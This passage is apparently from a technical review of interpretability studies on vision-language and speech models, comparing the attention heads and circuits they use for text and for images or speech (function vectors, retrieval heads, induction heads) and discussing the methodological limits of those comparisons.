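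The vector can also come from a written instruction. When the prompt asked one question about an image and the inserted vector came from a different question, the model attempted the inserted task 36% of the time. When the second question was put in the system prompt instead, the model attempted it only 9% of the time. Hendel and colleagues ran similar experiments with conflicting text tasks, but their models followed the inserted task far more often.

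### Function vectors for relations in pictures

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) applied the function-vector method to the decoders of OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B to find which heads carry information about a task. Each prompt had four pictures with text, such as "Q: banana. A: cup." for a picture of a cup above a banana, followed by a new picture and a new object. The prompt never named the relation, so the model had to infer from the pictures that the answer was the object above the one given.

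The uninformative prompts had four examples of four different relations (above, below, left and right) instead of shuffled answers. As in text models, a few heads in the middle layers had most of the effect. The researchers summed the averages of the top ten heads, which they chose separately for each relation, whereas Todd and colleagues had used one set of heads for all tasks. The researchers then adjusted each vector by gradient descent on 1,000 training pictures, with the model's weights frozen.

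The table gives accuracy in percent on synthetic pictures of objects that had not appeared in training.

| Method | OpenFlamingo | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Four examples in the prompt | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Function vector, no examples | 11.0 | 23.3 |
| Fine-tuned vector, no examples | 13.6 | 72.2 |

Each picture contained five objects besides the one in the question, so picking one of them at random would score 20%. Qwen3-VL barely beat this with examples or with the original vector, and OpenFlamingo scored below it. The original vectors are averages over prompts that the models mostly got wrong, whereas Todd and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly. The fine-tuned vector worked much better in Qwen3-VL. This shows that the model can respond to such a vector, but not that it produces one when it reads examples. The same limitation applies to the vectors that Yang, Cho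 and colleagues trained from scratch.

Real photographs are a better test because the models learned more from the examples. With relations such as "riding" and "carrying", four examples raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 39.9% to 57.7%. Fu and colleagues report that function vectors from a small set of heads also raised the score on photographs above its level without examples.

They also combined vectors to handle diagonal relations, such as "above and to the right". Given one example pair, with $x_1$ as the object in the question and $y_1$ as the answer, they inserted each of the four basic vectors in turn and weighted it by how well it predicted the answer:

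$$v = \sum_t w_t v_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}$$

Suppose the answer gets a probability of 0.3 with the vector for "above", 0.3 with "right", 0.1 with "below" and 0.1 with "left". The weights are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. On new pictures, the combined vectors scored 45.1% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 28.7% for four examples in the prompt. In OpenFlamingo, the scores were 16.8% and 8.1%. These results are better evidence that the vectors encode directions, because the researchers made the vectors without any diagonal examples.

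Fu and colleagues show that the function-vector method also works on prompts with images, though the results before fine-tuning are modest. All the prompts contained images, so the study doesn't show whether the same heads would carry the relation "above" if the scene were described in text.

Task vectors can also let a model use more examples than fit in a prompt. Qwen-VL uses 256 tokens per image and accepts 8,192 tokens of input, so a prompt can hold at most 32 images. Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, got around this limit by averaging each head's output at the last token over many short prompts. They used REINFORCE to choose which heads should receive their averages, as Hojel and colleagues had done in the inpainting model. The method beat prompting without examples and most prompts with a few examples.

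### Different circuits for the same task

A shared task vector leaves open whether a model uses the same components on text and images. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared complete circuits for five tasks, each in a text and an image version:

- counting objects in a list or a picture
- doing a sum given as text or as an image of the text
- naming the colour of, say, the third object from the left
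- recalling a fact about a person or landmark, given by name or by photograph
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

The prompts had no worked examples, only the data (text or image), a question and the last position, where the model answers. The models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's decoder had trained on images from the start, while Qwen's began as a text-only model.

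Nikankin and colleagues scored every attention head and MLP neuron at each position using attribution patching with integrated gradients. The corrupted input was another prompt for the same task with a different answer. For each version of a task, text or image, they kept the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 80%. These circuits contained on average 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which have more tokens to process.

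To compare two circuits, they used the same overlap ratio as Żukowska and colleagues, known as the intersection over union (IoU), and corrected it for chance:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

For example, two circuits of 100 components that share 40 have an IoU of 40/160, or 0.25. If random circuits of the same size had an IoU of 0.1, the corrected overlap would be 0.15/0.9, or about 17%. The measured overlap averaged 18%, but differed greatly between parts of the prompt.

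| Part of the prompt | Components shared | Effect of swapping the components |
|---|---|---|
| Data | almost none | faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | small |
| Last position | 38% | small |

The last column comes from a second experiment. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the components at the question words in a text circuit with those selected on images, then measured faithfulness on text prompts again. They did the reverse for images, and repeated the test at the data and the last position. The swapped components worked nearly as well as the originals at the question and the last position, but not at the data.

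The low overlap at the question is surprising because the question is almost the same text in both versions. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the model has redundant components that can do the same job. The search may also lower the figure. Żukowska and colleagues got somewhat different circuits for one class of photographs each time they changed the sample, and Nikankin and colleagues don't report how much two circuits for the same task and modality would overlap. The IoU also falls when circuits differ in size. A text circuit entirely inside an image circuit twice as large would have an IoU of only 0.5. Both problems make 18% an underestimate of what the modalities share, but they are unlikely to explain an overlap as low as 12%.

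The result for the data positions also needs some caution, because the swap there was cruder than at the question, which may account for part of the damage. A word has no single counterpart among the image tokens, so the researchers ignored position and switched on each swapped component at every data position.

### Moving image activations to earlier layers

The models usually did better on the text versions. Qwen2-VL, for example, got 99.2% of the sums right as text and 67.6% as images. Pixtral was an exception on two tasks, including counting. Nikankin and colleagues found that activations at image tokens become more similar to those for the matching text in successive layers. But the similarity is highest in late layers, after much of the data has already reached the question and last positions.

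They therefore used back-patching, which saves the image tokens' activations from a later layer and inserts them at an earlier one in a second run. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. Repeating the step more than once usually lowered accuracy.

An extra pass through some layers could help by giving the model more computation, whatever the format of the activations. As a control, the researchers gave text tokens the same extra pass, and the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases. They chose the best of several hundred layer combinations for each model and task, and describe no separate test set for the chosen one, so some of the 4.6 points probably comes from selection. Gains of 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs are harder to attribute to selection, though they searched for the best layers there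 too.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, did the reverse in PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model, replacing late activations with early ones. The model's predictions hardly changed when they did this at image tokens, but changed drastically when they did it at text tokens. They conclude that image representations stay much the same from layer to layer. Alternatively, information from the image may already have passed to other positions by the later layers, which would fit Nikankin and colleagues' account. But the last token's attention to the image was highest near the end of the model, which counts against this explanation.

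### How a shared task can use separate heads

The findings on task vectors and on circuits are compatible because a task vector doesn't have to carry the data. Suppose one head reads the name "Japan" from text, another recognises Japan from image tokens, and both write the same direction into the residual stream at the last position. Later layers can then combine "Japan" with "name the capital" regardless of where either came from. A task vector from text would work on an image query, and the circuits would differ at the data positions and overlap more near the answer, which is what Luo and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues found.

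The task vector itself could also come from different heads. In the earlier example of a function vector, two heads wrote (5, 1) and (2, 3), which add to (7, 4). Two other heads that wrote (4, 2) and (3, 2) when reading image examples would produce the same vector. Luo and colleagues saved only the total, so their results don't show which heads produced it. Nikankin and colleagues' results don't show this either, because their prompts contained no examples from which to infer a task.

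A direct test of whether the text and image heads are separate, which none of these studies ran, would be to calculate every head's function-vector score twice in one model, once with text examples and once with image examples of the same tasks. Researchers could then remove the heads that score highly only on text and measure few-shot accuracy on both kinds of example. If the heads are separate, accuracy should fall on text but not on images. Removing the heads that score highly only on images should lower accuracy on images but not on text.

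### Retrieval heads for text and images

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for retrieval heads, which find the relevant passage in a long input. In text-only models, one way to identify them is to look for heads that copy the answer word by word from the passage. That doesn't work when the evidence is a photograph, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, measured attention from the question to the evidence instead:

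$$S(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in E} A_{ij}, \qquad \text{retrieval score} = S(q) - S(\text{"N/A"})$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens and $E$ is the set of tokens in the relevant text or image. The second term repeats the measurement with "N/A" in place of the question, which removes attention that the evidence would receive regardless of the question.

Li and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen and Gemma families on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens that mixed text and images. They compared the top 5% of heads for text retrieval with the top 5% for image retrieval. On average, 51% of the text retrieval heads were also image retrieval heads (range 18% to 64%). Two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their heads.

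They also replaced the relevant sentence with an image of it. The heads for finding the sentence still overlapped with the ordinary text heads by 79% on average, even though it now came through the image encoder. Which heads the model uses therefore seems to depend more on what it has to find than on whether that arrives as text or as an image.

The 51% is higher than Nikankin and colleagues' 18%, partly because the two studies count differently. Two sets of equal size that share 51% of their members have an IoU of 0.51/1.49, or about 0.34. Li and colleagues also measured only attention, while Nikankin and colleagues included MLP neurons and treated a component at two positions as two components.

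To test whether the models need these heads, Li and colleagues masked them in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the top 5% is 58 heads. Masking each task's own heads caused severe failures in finding both text and images. Masking random heads, even from the same layers, did much less damage. On questions about long documents, masking the retrieval heads for all the tasks together cut the score from 48.2% to 5.7% on one benchmark and from 71.2% to 8.9% on another. Masking random heads left scores of 32.2% and 52.6%, so part of the drop comes from masking that many heads, whichever they are. These experiments show that the selected heads matter, but they don't show that the heads found only on text are unnecessary for images.

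### What the heads inherit from the language model

Of the 58 top text retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also among the top 5% in Qwen3-8B, its text-only relative, whereas about three would be expected by chance. Previous-token heads also overlap between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and its text-only base.

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, found a similar pattern for images. They gave each model several photographs and a question naming an object in one of them, such as a zebra, and looked for the heads that attend most to the right photograph. They tested InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL in two sizes. The two families have different image encoders and training data, but models of the same size share a language model. The two larger models had 86 of their top 100 heads in common, and the two smaller models had 80. At each size, the top three heads were the same in both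 models.

This is the clearest case of the same heads taking on an image task in separately trained models. The natural explanation is that both members of a pair start from the same language model weights. On another benchmark, head 10 of layer 21 alone picked the right photograph out of ten 78.7% to 83.6% of the time across all four models. CLIP was right 57.3% of the time, but it had to compare whole images with text and could not use the rest of the prompt.

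Because attention doesn't show what a head passes on, Park and colleagues also trained a small network for each head to identify the right photograph from the head's output. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads by this measure were also in the top 100 by attention. Removing the heads that scored highly on both measures damaged the model's answers most consistently. The effect of removing heads that scored highly on only one measure was harder to distinguish from the effect of removing random heads.

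### How the choice of test changes the heads

An overlap of about half between text and image heads may not be due to modality, because other changes to the test can have as large an effect. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, varied how they searched Qwen3-VL-8B for heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. Searches on two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. Changing the type of question left a median of 55 shared heads, and measuring attention from different tokens left 49, even though every search used images. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect with input length, as only 60% of the image retrieval heads at 128,000 tokens were also in the set at 8,000. To isolate the effect of modality, a comparison has to keep the type of question, the input length and the measuring position the same.

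*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) compares the attention heads that trace an answer back to its source in long documents. It reports that most of these heads serve both text and images, although some of the highest-ranked ones serve only one. The overlap between text and image heads was higher when heads were scored by causal effect than by average attention.

Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether the heads they had identified affect the answer. They blocked each set's attention to the image while the model named the object in a photograph, then did the same with random heads from the same layers. Two sets, both found by measuring attention from the words of a request such as "Find the truck", lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 when blocked, far more than any of 250 random sets. Sets found from attention at the last token lowered it no more than random ones did.

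They then forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and tested whether the answer changed to match it. None of their sets of heads steered the answer better than random heads from the same layers. Scores for the random sets ranged from -0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with a single random set could have supported almost any conclusion.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for heads with broader roles. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a head's output which of eight functions a question required, such as recognising objects, recalling facts or doing arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the selected heads served more than one function. Suppressing the top 10% of heads for a function usually did much more harm than suppressing random ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it reduced accuracy on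 arithmetic to zero, compared with 66% when random heads were suppressed.

Results on other benchmarks were inconsistent. Suppressing the object-recognition heads cut Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on one set of questions about photographs from 54% to 7%, but left the 7-billion-parameter version at 55%. The study also compares different functions rather than one task in two modalities, so separate heads for vision and language could reflect the difference in tasks.

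Heads that attend strongly to images aren't always necessary. In Shanbhag and colleagues' experiments, removing the 20 heads that attended most to the image lowered the share of correct captions from 83% to 66%, but the share of correct answers to questions about images stayed at 68%.

### Induction heads in a speech model

Speech allows a closer comparison with induction in text than images do. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studies SpiritLM, a version of the text model Llama 2 7B trained further on a mixture of text and speech. SpiritLM divides speech into short sounds from a fixed vocabulary, so exact repeats occur and researchers can measure an induction score on both text and speech tokens.

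Pouw and colleagues gave a model prompts containing written sentences followed by recordings of them, and then a new sentence to speak. They ranked the model's heads by induction score separately for text tokens and speech tokens. The top 50 heads for text and the top 50 for speech had 25 in common, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

They then set groups of heads to zero. Removing either full group of 50 greatly reduced the model's ability to learn the task from the examples. Removing only the 25 speech-specific heads did similar damage, while removing the 25 text-specific heads did less, and removing random heads had little effect. Heads that do the same kind of matching can specialise in one modality, and the model can depend on these heads even when it also has shared ones. However, the model always output speech, which would favour the speech heads. Testing the reverse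 task, transcribing speech into text, would show whether the text-specific heads then matter more.
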